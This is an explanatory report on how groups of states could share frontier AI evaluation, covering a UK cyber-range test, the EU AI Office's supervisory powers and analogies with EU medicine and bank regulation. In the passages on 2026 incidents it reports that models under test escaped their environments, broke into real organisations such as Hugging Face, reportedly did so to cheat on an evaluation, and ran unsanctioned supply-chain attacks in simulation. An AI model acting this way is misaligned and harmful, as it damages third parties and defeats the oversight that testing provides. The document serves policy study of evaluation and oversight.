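# Shared AI evaluation for groups of states: the EU AI Office and the proposals for Africa and Southeast Asia

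## What AI evaluation involves and why states would share it

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. Governments mostly want evaluations of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, and firms can build it into many products, so the same model may help a pupil with homework and look for weaknesses in a power company's network. Governments worry most about dangerous capabilities, abilities that could enable severe harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or helping to make a biological weapon.

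A few governments have set up technical bodies to test for such capabilities. Most began as "AI safety institutes", and some have since changed their names. Most states have no such body, although their citizens use the same models and their hospitals and ministries face the same attackers. One remedy is pooling, in which several states put staff, money, computing power, tests or bargaining power into one arrangement and share the results. A regional evaluator is a body that tests models on behalf of several states in a region. The European Union has one, while Africa and Southeast Asia have so far produced mainly proposals and early steps. How much pooling could help them depends on which parts of evaluation are involved, because some are much easier to share than others.

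### One cyber test from start to finish

An evaluation has six stages: choosing a risk, building or adapting a test, getting access to the model, running the test, judging the result and acting on it. A British case shows what each stage requires. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two models from the American company OpenAI had broken into a simulated company network without human help.

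The institute chose the risk years earlier. It has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since 2023, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It began by questioning chatbots, moved on to puzzles in which a model must exploit a weakness to find a hidden "flag", and then built cyber ranges, which are whole simulated networks. By late 2026 it wanted to know whether a model could get into a company network with good defences and no deliberately planted way in. Choosing a risk requires almost no computing power and nobody's permission, but it does require people who know how real attackers work and what the state most needs to protect. The institute could consult the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency.

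Building the test took far more work. The institute and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months designing, building and securing the range, named Zero Energy, and the NCSC reviewed the design, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The institute needed a new range because models had completed its older ones. One of these, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack that the institute thinks would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version completed it in 6 of 10, the AI Security Institute found, and also solved Cooling Tower, a range that no model had finished before. Models then solved Zero Energy at the first try. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete.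 An evaluator that wants to track frontier cyber capability therefore has to keep a team building new tests for as long as models keep improving.

For four days in November, shortly before the public launch, OpenAI let the institute use a copy of GPT-6.2 Astra without its cyber safeguards, according to Constantin. Those safeguards make the public product refuse or limit help with hacking, so testing that product would have measured the safeguards and the model's underlying ability together. Only the developer could supply this version. Model access comes in several levels, from the public product to the model's own files, and money and skill don't guarantee an evaluator the higher ones.

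To run such a test, an evaluator connects the model to a program that repeatedly passes the model's commands to a computer inside the range and returns the output, often for many hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the model tested on The Last Ones had a standard kit of hacking tools and a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is older still, failed every run.

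If the median is a fair guide to the average, the 12 successful runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000 in all, which is very little next to five months of specialist work. But testing many models on many tasks can be expensive. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts one exercise with nine models and nine sets of tasks at about $40,000. A tight budget can also produce a falsely reassuring result. Claude Mythos Preview was still getting further into The Last Ones when it reached its 100-million-token limit, and the British institute warned in July 2026 that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An evaluator pays to use the developer's computers when it tests a closed model, but it can run a model whose files are public on chips it owns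 or rents.

Cyber tests also require engineers who can confine the model to the test environment. In several incidents in 2026, models under test attacked real systems outside the exercise. The institute examined this tendency in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), simulating every action so that nothing could reach a real target.

Even a result of twelve successes out of twelve needs interpretation. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), from the news site Thesis9, lists the limits that the institute attached to its result. No security team was watching the network and responding, so the test did not show whether the model could avoid detection. The range was smaller than most company networks. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, roughly as if an attacker already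 had a foothold. However, the institute regards the result as a minimum, since a model that passes a test may be capable of more than the test requires. Weighing these points takes people who can read long records of what the model did and people who know the systems at risk. A British team can judge how Zero Energy compares with a British company, but it is poorly placed to judge how it compares with a Kenyan mobile-payment service.

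The last stage is action. After the British test, OpenAI launched the model with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cyber help and extra vetting for customers who wanted broader access, though it is unclear how much of this was a response to the test. The NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience at once. Few states can make a foreign developer change a model, but any state can tell its own hospitals and banks to install updates, restrict access and keep proper logs. The institute gave much the same advice after its April test.

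### What a small state can do

Few governments can assemble the staff, computing power and model access that AI evaluation requires. Britain's AI Security Institute lists £66 million in funding a year, more than 100 technical staff, priority use of computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, and access to leading models before release. In October 2026 the British government promised it another £120 million, according to *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in Hürriyet Daily News. A small state may be able to pay the few thousand dollars for a set of evaluation runs, but it will have more trouble hiring people whom AI companies and richer governments also want. Developers also have little commercial reason to give the government of a minor market access to an unreleased model. The think-tank ISIS Malaysia observed in 2025 that many Southeast Asian states lack the research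 infrastructure and technical expertise for work such as auditing a company's private algorithms.

A state in this position can do without evaluations. It then learns what a model can do from the news, or from an attack.

A government can also rely on what developers and foreign institutes publish. This costs little and is a sensible minimum, since the warning about Zero Energy is as useful in Accra as in London. But the publisher chooses the risks, the models and the date, and withholds some details for good reasons. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's institute has argued for as much openness as possible about aims and methods while withholding dangerous details, such as cyber datasets and ways around safeguards. A government that was not part of the test therefore gets the conclusion but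 cannot check it. Agreements between institutes can give them access to more of the material. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) records that the American and British institutes agreed in April 2024 to share evaluation datasets and carry out joint red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output. Singapore signed a cooperation memorandum with Britain that November. Such agreements tend to be between partners that each have something to offer.

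A state can do modest testing on its own, since a small team can run public sets of questions with existing software such as Inspect or Moonshot. France's institute advises evaluators with few resources to first establish which decision the work will inform and what result would change it, then start with light tests and go deeper only where these show a signal. But leading models already score so highly on many public tests that the scores no longer distinguish them, and the tests that still do take months to build.

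The remaining option is pooling, and Zero Energy shows why it appeals. Most of the work went into building the range, and each further run took little effort. Building it took one team five months of expert work, so ten states that each built their own would spend fifty. This saving has a limit, because a test loses value if its contents leak into developers' training data, and every additional holder makes a leak more likely.

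### Three forms of pooling

Under a *central authority*, one body tests models and decides how to act on the results for all the member states. The European Union's AI Office, for example, supervises general-purpose models for 27 states under the EU's AI Act. A central authority can handle every stage, including action against a developer, but only if its members give it legal power over firms.

In a *network*, national bodies share methods and results, and each government draws its own conclusions. The international network of state AI institutes works this way, and Malaysia has championed a similar one for Southeast Asia. ISIS Malaysia thought that a network might suit the region better than a separate institute in every country, because the countries' resources are so unequal. Networks are comparatively easy to set up because no government gives up authority. They are least useful to the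 states that need the most help, since a government with no evaluators has nobody to apply the shared methods.

A *hub* is one well-equipped state that tests AI systems for other states. Singapore is the natural candidate in Southeast Asia. A hub can give less well-equipped neighbours results before they have trained their own teams, but those neighbours depend on which risks the host chooses to test for and on the access developers give it. Developers may grant that access only on condition that the host keeps the findings to itself.

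These forms can mix. A network may rely so heavily on its strongest member that that member serves as a hub, and a central authority may leave some of the testing to national institutes.

### The international network of AI institutes

The network that links the existing institutes began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member and Singapore the only Southeast Asian one.

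The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science compare methods, publish advice and have tested models jointly. In July 2026 they met in Seoul and completed their first best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide is for outside evaluators, including new ones, and much of it is practical. For instance, it recommends that evaluators tune prompts on one set of questions and report results only on another, and that they start with small runs to catch errors before paying for a full one.

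The guide covers existing tests that a computer can mark automatically. It leaves out how to build a test, how to interpret results, and red-teaming. It also leaves out evaluations, such as Zero Energy, of models that act over many steps with software tools, which the network plans to cover next. For now, a new institute in Africa or Southeast Asia could use the guide to run a competent first evaluation, but it would still be far from running a test like the British one.

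Governments have begun to call for such help to reach further. In September 2026 leaders and ministers from 21 countries, with the European Commission, called for every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Singapore signed, but the United States, China and Britain did not. In November nine governments, including those of Britain and Sierra Leone, and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which Government.nl published. No Southeast Asian government signed it. The signatories see a role for the network in making methods and results more accessible across regions, and they agreed to create a public repository that could hold testing protocols and results. Neither text sets aside money or staff for a regional evaluator.

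### The three regional organisations

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has eleven member states. The newest, Timor-Leste, joined in October 2025. ASEAN is an intergovernmental body whose member governments decide by consensus, so a single objection can hold up a decision.

The African Union has 55 member states and is based in Addis Ababa. It too works mainly through agreement among governments, which carry out its decisions themselves. In July 2024 it endorsed a Continental AI Strategy.

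The European Union has 27 member states and is largely supranational, meaning that many of its laws bind governments and firms directly, even in states that voted against them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes those laws and helps enforce them. The AI Office is part of the Commission.

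## How the EU AI Office supervises models for 27 states

The European Union has gone further than any other group of states in giving one body the supervision of AI models. The AI Office is part of the Commission's department for digital policy and uses the Commission's powers. It is two years old but could not compel developers to do anything until 2 August 2026, so its enforcement record covers only four months.

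### Which supervisor handles what

The EU's AI Act treats models, such as GPT-6 Astra, differently from systems. A system is a product built around a model, such as a customer-service chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. The Commission, acting through the AI Office, supervises the companies that provide general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are headquartered. National authorities in the 27 member states supervise most systems. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the systems that EU institutions use, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

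Supervising models centrally avoids a problem the EU has had with its data protection law, the GDPR. National authorities enforce that law, and critics say some of them are inconsistent and have too few resources. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) points out that the Commission fines model providers directly. A developer therefore gains nothing by putting its European office in a country with a weak regulator.

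Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, for example from cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control over the model. They must report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed a voluntary Code of Practice on how to meet these duties. Meta had not signed when Christoph wrote in May 2026, and the Commission says in its guidelines that companies outside the code should expect more questions. Providers of models that reached the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor.

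In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and moved supervision of some AI systems from national authorities to the AI Office. When one company makes both a model and the system built on it, the Office now supervises both. According to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the same applies to companies in one corporate group, and the Office also gained authority over AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise AI in several sensitive areas, including policing, border control, courts, banks and products covered by their own safety laws.

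OpenAI, for instance, makes both ChatGPT and the model behind it, so the AI Office supervises both. If a firm in Tallinn builds a travel-booking assistant on the same model, the Estonian authority supervises the assistant and the AI Office supervises the model. The amendment also postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. For now, the amendment leaves national authorities with less to enforce and the Office with more.

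### A case from first question to fine

If the Office suspected that a company was selling a model that could break into well-defended networks, with easily bypassed safeguards, it would normally start by talking to the company. According to WSGR Data Advisor, the Office has described "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred first tool and may turn to its formal powers if the talks do not settle its concerns.

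Article 91 of the Act lets it demand documents and information, such as the company's own cyber test results and its reasons for thinking the safeguards are sufficient. The company can be fined for refusing to answer or giving a misleading answer, even if the model later proves harmless. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission also reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations.

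Under Article 92 the Office can test the model after consulting the AI Board, on which the member states sit. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* gives two grounds for testing. The Office may check whether a company is meeting its obligations, but only if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also investigate a systemic risk at EU level, in particular after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel. A suspected hacking ability would fit the second ground, so the Office might not have to finish requesting information before it tests the model.

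The Act mentions access through a programming interface and access to source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted two weeks before the powers began, is much more detailed. The Commission may ask for the model's weights (the numerical values that make up the trained model), access to the computers that run it, and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. The company must also remove technical limits that would seriously hamper the test, presumably including cyber safeguards like those missing from the copy that OpenAI lent to the British institute. The Commission can also require the company to turn off logging, so that the company cannot watch what the testers try.

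If the evaluation confirms the suspicion, the Commission can require the company under Article 93 to meet its obligations or reduce the risk. In the most serious cases, it can require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The company can instead offer commitments, such as stricter vetting of customers who want help with cyber tasks. The Commission can make these binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases.

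Article 101 caps fines at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% cap applies to any company with turnover above €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum fine at more than €9 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply.

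All this could take many months, during which a dangerous model might stay on sale. The implementing regulation therefore allows interim measures in urgent cases. The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest.

### Who would carry out the tests

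The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can select them through an open call or procurement, draw them from a standing list, or directly appoint members of the scientific panel. Experts must keep what they learn confidential and have adequate security to protect it. The developer can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

The Commission must also consider whether an expert shares owners, managers or staff with an AI provider, and whether the expert has had a contract with one in at least the past 12 months. This could be a problem, because many people who can test frontier models learned how by working with developers. The regulation does not ban such ties outright, and the Commission may need that flexibility, since Christoph considers the pool of qualified outside evaluators even smaller than the Office's own team.

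The Commission has also sought to buy testing work before any particular case arises. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance on AI safety, in six lots. Five covered risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and wider social harms. The sixth was for software to evaluate agents, which are models that act over many steps with software tools. Another region could copy this fairly easily, because buying tests requires a budget but no legal power over developers.

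### The first requests

The Office first used its new powers on 24 August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent developers a letter titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler found more complex than its title suggested. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release, according to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She did not name the developers, and said that the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them.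 The Office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, since many had published little or nothing about their training data. The recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and ignoring that one can lead to a fine.

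The most difficult cases involve models that attacked real organisations while their developers were testing them. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that they did it to cheat on the evaluation they were taking. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three other organisations during tests. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo) reports that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July, two days before its powers began.

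Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on a Euronews report. In November the Commission asked for more information, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

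In a separate case in May, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the incident report the Act required, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

### Whether the Act covers models in testing

These incidents raised an unsettled legal question about how far the AI Act applies to a model before its release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, in the copy on SpringLex, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. On a plain reading, a model that breaks out of a laboratory before launch is not yet a general-purpose model under the Act, and its developer has no duties under these rules. For this reason, The New York Times called the Hugging Face break-in a murky area for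 enforcement, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is a product law whose basic concepts concern placing products on the market and putting them into service.

The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". There is a good practical reason for this, since developers can hardly be expected to deal with a model's dangers before selling it unless their duty begins before the sale. The missing RubyGems report also supports an earlier start, unless the models involved were already on the market.

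Even if developers have duties during testing, the Office may not be able to demand access to an unreleased model. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but Gori said there was no clear consensus on using the powers in this way. Some of the penalties also don't suit unreleased models, because a company cannot withdraw a model it has not launched. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, noted that a company could also say it had shut down the offending model and moved to another. He suggested that regulators spell out other measures they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem.

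The exemption looks weaker when a developer runs a new test on a model already on sale, since its wording covers only the period before release. Its other limits will probably stay unclear until the Commission takes a formal decision and a court reviews it. The answer could determine whether the Office can test models before launch. The British institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra shortly before launch, when the result could still influence the safeguards. If the Office has to wait for the launch, millions of people may be using a model before the Office's testers start work.

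### Staff and the charge of slowness

In June 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports these figures from a parliamentary reply by Virkkunen. Stan counted 36 people in the unit in late July, and the New York Times counted about 40 in September. Much of the rest of the Office does other work, such as promoting AI research and innovation. The Commission can also get cyber expertise from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic has offered ENISA access to its Mythos model.

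The think-tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. The safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit together had 71 people in the summer of 2026, and the Commission expected about 40 more posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. That would bring the two units to about 111 people, though the compliance unit also handles other parts of the Act. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had earlier asked for at least 200 people in the two units.

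The AI Office's safety unit, which covers 27 states, is less than half the size of the technical team at Britain's AI Security Institute, which serves one country and has no such law to enforce. At least two AI Office staff moved to the British institute in 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Pooling legal authority did not give the EU a large testing team. Member states still have to fund the posts, and the Office has to compete for staff.

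Voss has also said that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods do not suit such a fast-changing technology. The Commission says it has "everything in place" to enforce safeguards. Virkkunen said in Dublin on 14 October that enforcement had begun, and cited the requests on security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act for the Parliament, agrees that the legal powers exist but wants the Commission to give the Office more political backing, money and expertise.

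The Commission's record with an earlier law suggests that it is not being unusually slow. It began enforcing the Digital Services Act against the largest online platforms in August 2023 and opened proceedings against X within months. Christoph notes that none of those early cases led to a fine in the first year. But the team behind them was larger and had years of experience with competition law. A year is also a long time to wait for a decision about a frontier model, because its developer may have replaced it by then.

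### Authority without test results

By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced any completed evaluation by the Office, and the Office had published no findings of its own about what a frontier model can do. The Commission's public statements about enforcing the rules on models concerned requests for information. Uuk reports that in November Pour Demain, two other organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers were still urging EU leaders to follow those requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The Office may have run tests it has not disclosed, and the EU can take part in joint testing through the international network of institutes.

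Until it does, the Office must rely heavily on developers' reports. The November letter objects that the most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check them. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives an example of how much can depend on a developer's choices. When GPT-6 Astra refused a dangerous task in a test of its abilities, OpenAI cautiously counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. Another company could count the same refusals as failures, which would make its model look less dangerous. An evaluator that applies one rule to both models can compare them fairly, whereas an official reading two company reports may not notice that the companies counted refusals differently. Martino Lena doubts that more testing alone would settle such questions, and wants the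 Office to keep a public list of the points at which developers must explain their choices. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

The European case so far provides evidence about authority and the division of labour, but not yet about whether a group of states can produce good test results together. Twenty-seven states have given one body legal power over the world's largest AI companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic will hand over documents to it. The AI Office is an imperfect model for a regional evaluator elsewhere, because it has mainly acted as a regulator and its powers rest on EU treaties that have no close equivalent in most other regions.

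The Office's authority is valuable to a small member state even without test results. Malta has about half a million inhabitants, so a developer could lose the whole Maltese market with little effect on its business. Through the Office, Malta can join other states in credibly threatening to close a market of about 450 million people. It does not have to write its own law on frontier models, hire specialists to read the technical documentation or negotiate with OpenAI alone. A start-up in Estonia that builds on an American model can report the model's provider through a dedicated channel, and people who work with a provider can report violations through a separate one. The 60 independent experts on the scientific panel support national authorities as well as the Office.

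Malta and Estonia still have to set up and fund authorities for the AI systems the Act leaves to them. Each has a seat on the AI Board, but neither can order the Office to test a particular model. Much of what the Office collects will be business secrets, which the Commission has to protect, so a government may learn that a case has closed without learning what the model did. To find out whether a new model can break into a company network, both countries still depend on what developers and foreign institutes publish, as states outside the EU do.

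## Deciding which tasks to share and which to keep national

The EU's member states had shared technical work for decades before the EU set up the AI Office. They jointly assess medicines, banks, aircraft and pesticides, because each kind of assessment needs scarce experts, and they divide the work differently in each field. These arrangements show which parts of a technical judgement governments will hand to one another, and what tends to go wrong when they do.

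### Medicines: one national team works for everyone

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) leaves most scientific assessment to national agencies. Every member state is represented on EMA's committee for human medicines. When a company applies to sell a new medicine across the EU, the committee appoints one member as rapporteur and usually another as co-rapporteur. Their national agencies assess the company's dossier, and the rest of the committee reviews their work. The committee then gives an opinion, and the European Commission makes the binding decision.

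According to EMA's *Key figures in 2025*, the committee has up to 210 days to assess an application, not counting the time the company takes to answer questions, and the Commission then has 67 days to decide. In 2025 EMA received 105 applications and recommended 104 medicines. The whole procedure took 421 days on average.

Companies pay for nearly all of this. EMA's *Annual activity report 2025* (2026) puts the agency's budget at €600.2 million, with 91.4% of its income coming from fees and similar charges. It attributes about €234.7 million of assessment, monitoring and inspection work to national authorities. Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden account for about a third of that sum, while Bulgaria's share was €61,000 and Cyprus's €3,500. Larger countries do not always earn more. Malta earned €1.5 million and Iceland, which takes part without being an EU member, earned €2.7 million, while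 Romania, with many times their combined population, earned less than €1 million. A small agency can evidently win a good deal of work, perhaps by specialising.

A medicines agency that cannot assess a whole dossier can join a multinational assessment team. Agencies around the Baltic Sea launched the idea in 2012, according to EMA's *Multinational assessment team concept* (2023). One agency might assess how the company manufactures the medicine, another the laboratory and animal studies, and a third the clinical trials. EMA's current guide, *Multinational assessment teams* (2025), has the members agree in advance how to divide the work and the pay. EMA pays each agency directly and stays out of any dispute between them. The lead agency remains responsible for the quality of the whole report. In 2015 only about 10% of initial applications involved such a team, but almost every eligible country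 soon took part in one, according to Citeline's *EMA's Multinational Approach Brings All But Two Member States Into New Drug*.

The system's main weakness is a shortage of national assessors. The Swedish Medical Products Agency's *Recommendations to CMDh and EMA on the possibilities for optimization of processes* (2026), written for a project with 29 partners, calls for more capacity to serve as rapporteur. Companies make planning difficult by applying on unpredictable dates, and some submit immature dossiers that lead to long lists of questions and then large amounts of new data. The project also considered multinational teams for a separate procedure that national agencies run without EMA's coordination. It found that the teams could bring in scarce expertise and train smaller agencies, but could also duplicate work, overcomplicate simple cases and deter agencies that were unsure of being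 paid.

AI evaluators would have much less time than medicines regulators. A company cannot sell a new medicine in the EU until the Commission approves it, but the British institute had only four days with GPT-6.2 Astra. A regional evaluator that started looking for a lead state when a model arrived would be too late to test it. It would need standing teams, for instance one for cyberattacks and one for biological weapons, with a lead agency, a division of work and rates of pay already agreed.

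### Banks: mixed teams under an outside coordinator

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, 113 groups at the start of 2025. Each group has a joint supervisory team of staff from the ECB and the national supervisors concerned. The ECB appoints a coordinator, who generally comes from a different country from the bank and serves for three to five years. The team also includes national sub-coordinators and experts. National authorities choose their own members, but the ECB can require changes, according to the legal text on Better Regulation.

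The teams do the daily work but do not formally adopt the decisions. The ECB reports that it took 2,549 decisions about individual banks in 2025. Heads of ECB units adopted more than half of them under delegated powers. For the rest, the Supervisory Board, which includes the national supervisors, drafted the decisions, and the ECB's Governing Council adopted them by not objecting. Supervision cost €689.8 million that year, which the ECB recovers from the banks through fees.

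This system also depends on staff whom national authorities may not have. Cyprus Mail's *Audit finds holes in ECB's management of bank credit risk* (2023) reported that EU auditors found nine of 22 national supervisors provided too few people for the joint teams. The auditors also thought the ECB took too long to finalise its decisions on how much capital banks must hold, and that its method did not ensure the capital covered each bank's risks. The ECB (2023) defended the method in its reply. It has since shortened the process, and in 2025 it adopted the decisions from its annual review of banks six weeks earlier than in previous years.

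For AI, a mixed team would let a country with two good evaluators contribute them without running a whole assessment itself. An outside coordinator would also make it harder for a government to get a lenient report on a developer that was planning a large data centre in its country. But nine of 22 European supervisors struggle to staff joint teams, so a region where most states have no AI evaluators cannot rely on secondments alone. It would have to hire and train its own core team.

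Bulgaria's route into this system is a useful precedent for governments that want a national authority to issue the final decisions. From October 2020 until the country joined the euro in January 2026, the ECB decided how to supervise Bulgaria's largest banks and instructed the Bulgarian National Bank, which issued the decisions under its own name. Bulgarian supervisors worked in the joint teams throughout.

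### Aircraft and pesticides: a shared core with national decisions around it

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves the design of an aircraft type once for the whole EU. National authorities then certify individual aircraft, and certify and oversee most airlines. EASA's *Management of NAA Partnership Agreements and service contracts with QEs* describes how it can assign its own technical tasks to approved experts from national authorities under partnership agreements, and to other qualified organisations under service contracts.

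An airline certified in one member state can fly throughout the EU, so a weak aviation authority in that state puts the others at risk. EASA's *Article 62* (2018), which reproduces part of the EU's aviation safety law, requires authorities to train their staff properly and make technical decisions independently. The law also allows a state that cannot handle a task to transfer it to EASA or another state. A regional AI evaluator could offer its members the same option. A government could then keep a task while it had the staff and hand it over if its only specialist left.

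The EU's pesticide system has had more serious delays. A manufacturer sends its dossier on an active substance, the ingredient that kills the pest or weed, to one member state, called the rapporteur, which has about a year to write a draft assessment. The European Food Safety Authority then has experts from the other states review the draft and publishes a conclusion. The Commission proposes a decision and the member states vote on it. Rapporteurs often finish late because they have too few specialists. If an approval is about to expire, the Commission extends it and the substance stays on sale without an up-to-date assessment. In February 2025 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission may not grant such extensions automatically.

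Even a well-staffed assessment can run late, and governments can still disagree about what to do with the result. Experts from France, Hungary, the Netherlands and Sweden successfully drafted an assessment of the weedkiller glyphosate together, but the review overran and the Commission extended the approval by a year. In 2023 the member states did not reach the required majority for or against renewal, so the Commission renewed the approval for ten years.

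A late AI evaluation would have a similar effect, because a model normally stays on sale until somebody acts. A regional evaluator should therefore release urgent findings immediately, without waiting for a complete report.

The pesticide system also handles local differences sensibly. The EU approves only the active substance, and each state authorises the products that contain it. The system groups states with broadly similar conditions into three zones, and states in the same zone can use one another's assessments. A state can still add restrictions to suit its own soil, water or farming.

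### Which parts of an AI evaluation to pool

*Test design* gains the most from pooling, as the months spent on Zero Energy suggest. Following the medicines system, one agency could handle each part of a test, with a lead agency answerable for the whole. Governments should still decide together which risks to test for, since a test of attacks on company networks may matter less to a country whose main worry is phone fraud. They also need to agree on who may see the test, because it could leak.

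Access and consistency are better reasons than cost to share *running the tests*, which is often too cheap for the savings to justify a regional body. A developer is more likely to give a sensitive version of a model to one team than to eleven national teams, and one team can apply the same scoring rules to every model. A second country could repeat a sample of the runs, much as a co-rapporteur checks a rapporteur's work.

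*Expert staff* are worth pooling because few states need a full-time specialist in every risk. A region might keep a permanent core team and add staff seconded from national agencies. Seconded staff should return after a fixed period, or the regional body will leave member states without the few evaluators they have.

*Interpretation for local conditions* should stay national. A regional team can report that a model broke into a simulated company network, but someone in Nairobi or Vientiane has to work out which local hospitals run similar software, how quickly they install updates and who would notice an intruder. One or two people who understand the regional report and know the national cybersecurity agency could do much of this work. A state that cannot spare even them will get little from membership.

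*The decision to restrict a model* involves political responsibility as well as evidence. A government that blocks a model may protect its banks, but it also takes a tool away from its businesses and students, and it has to answer to them. Even in the EU, medicine experts give an opinion and the Commission decides, partly because EU law limits how much discretion an agency can have. In Africa and Southeast Asia, the natural starting point is for the regional evaluator to make recommendations and for each government to decide. Governments could still coordinate, for example by agreeing in advance to issue a joint warning within a day of a certain test result.

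*Secure computing* is partly worth sharing, depending on the kind of model and on who controls it.

### Where to run the tests

An evaluator needs computers to run the model and computers to run the test environment, such as a cyber range. Running the model usually takes specialised AI chips, but the test environment can run on ordinary servers. The two sets of machines can be in different places.

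A central secure facility gives the evaluator the most control. The evaluator can store dangerous test material there, disconnect the machines from the internet and test a model with downloadable weights after removing its safeguards. But the members must pay for guards, security engineers, a reliable power supply, and chips that become outdated quickly and may stand idle between tests.

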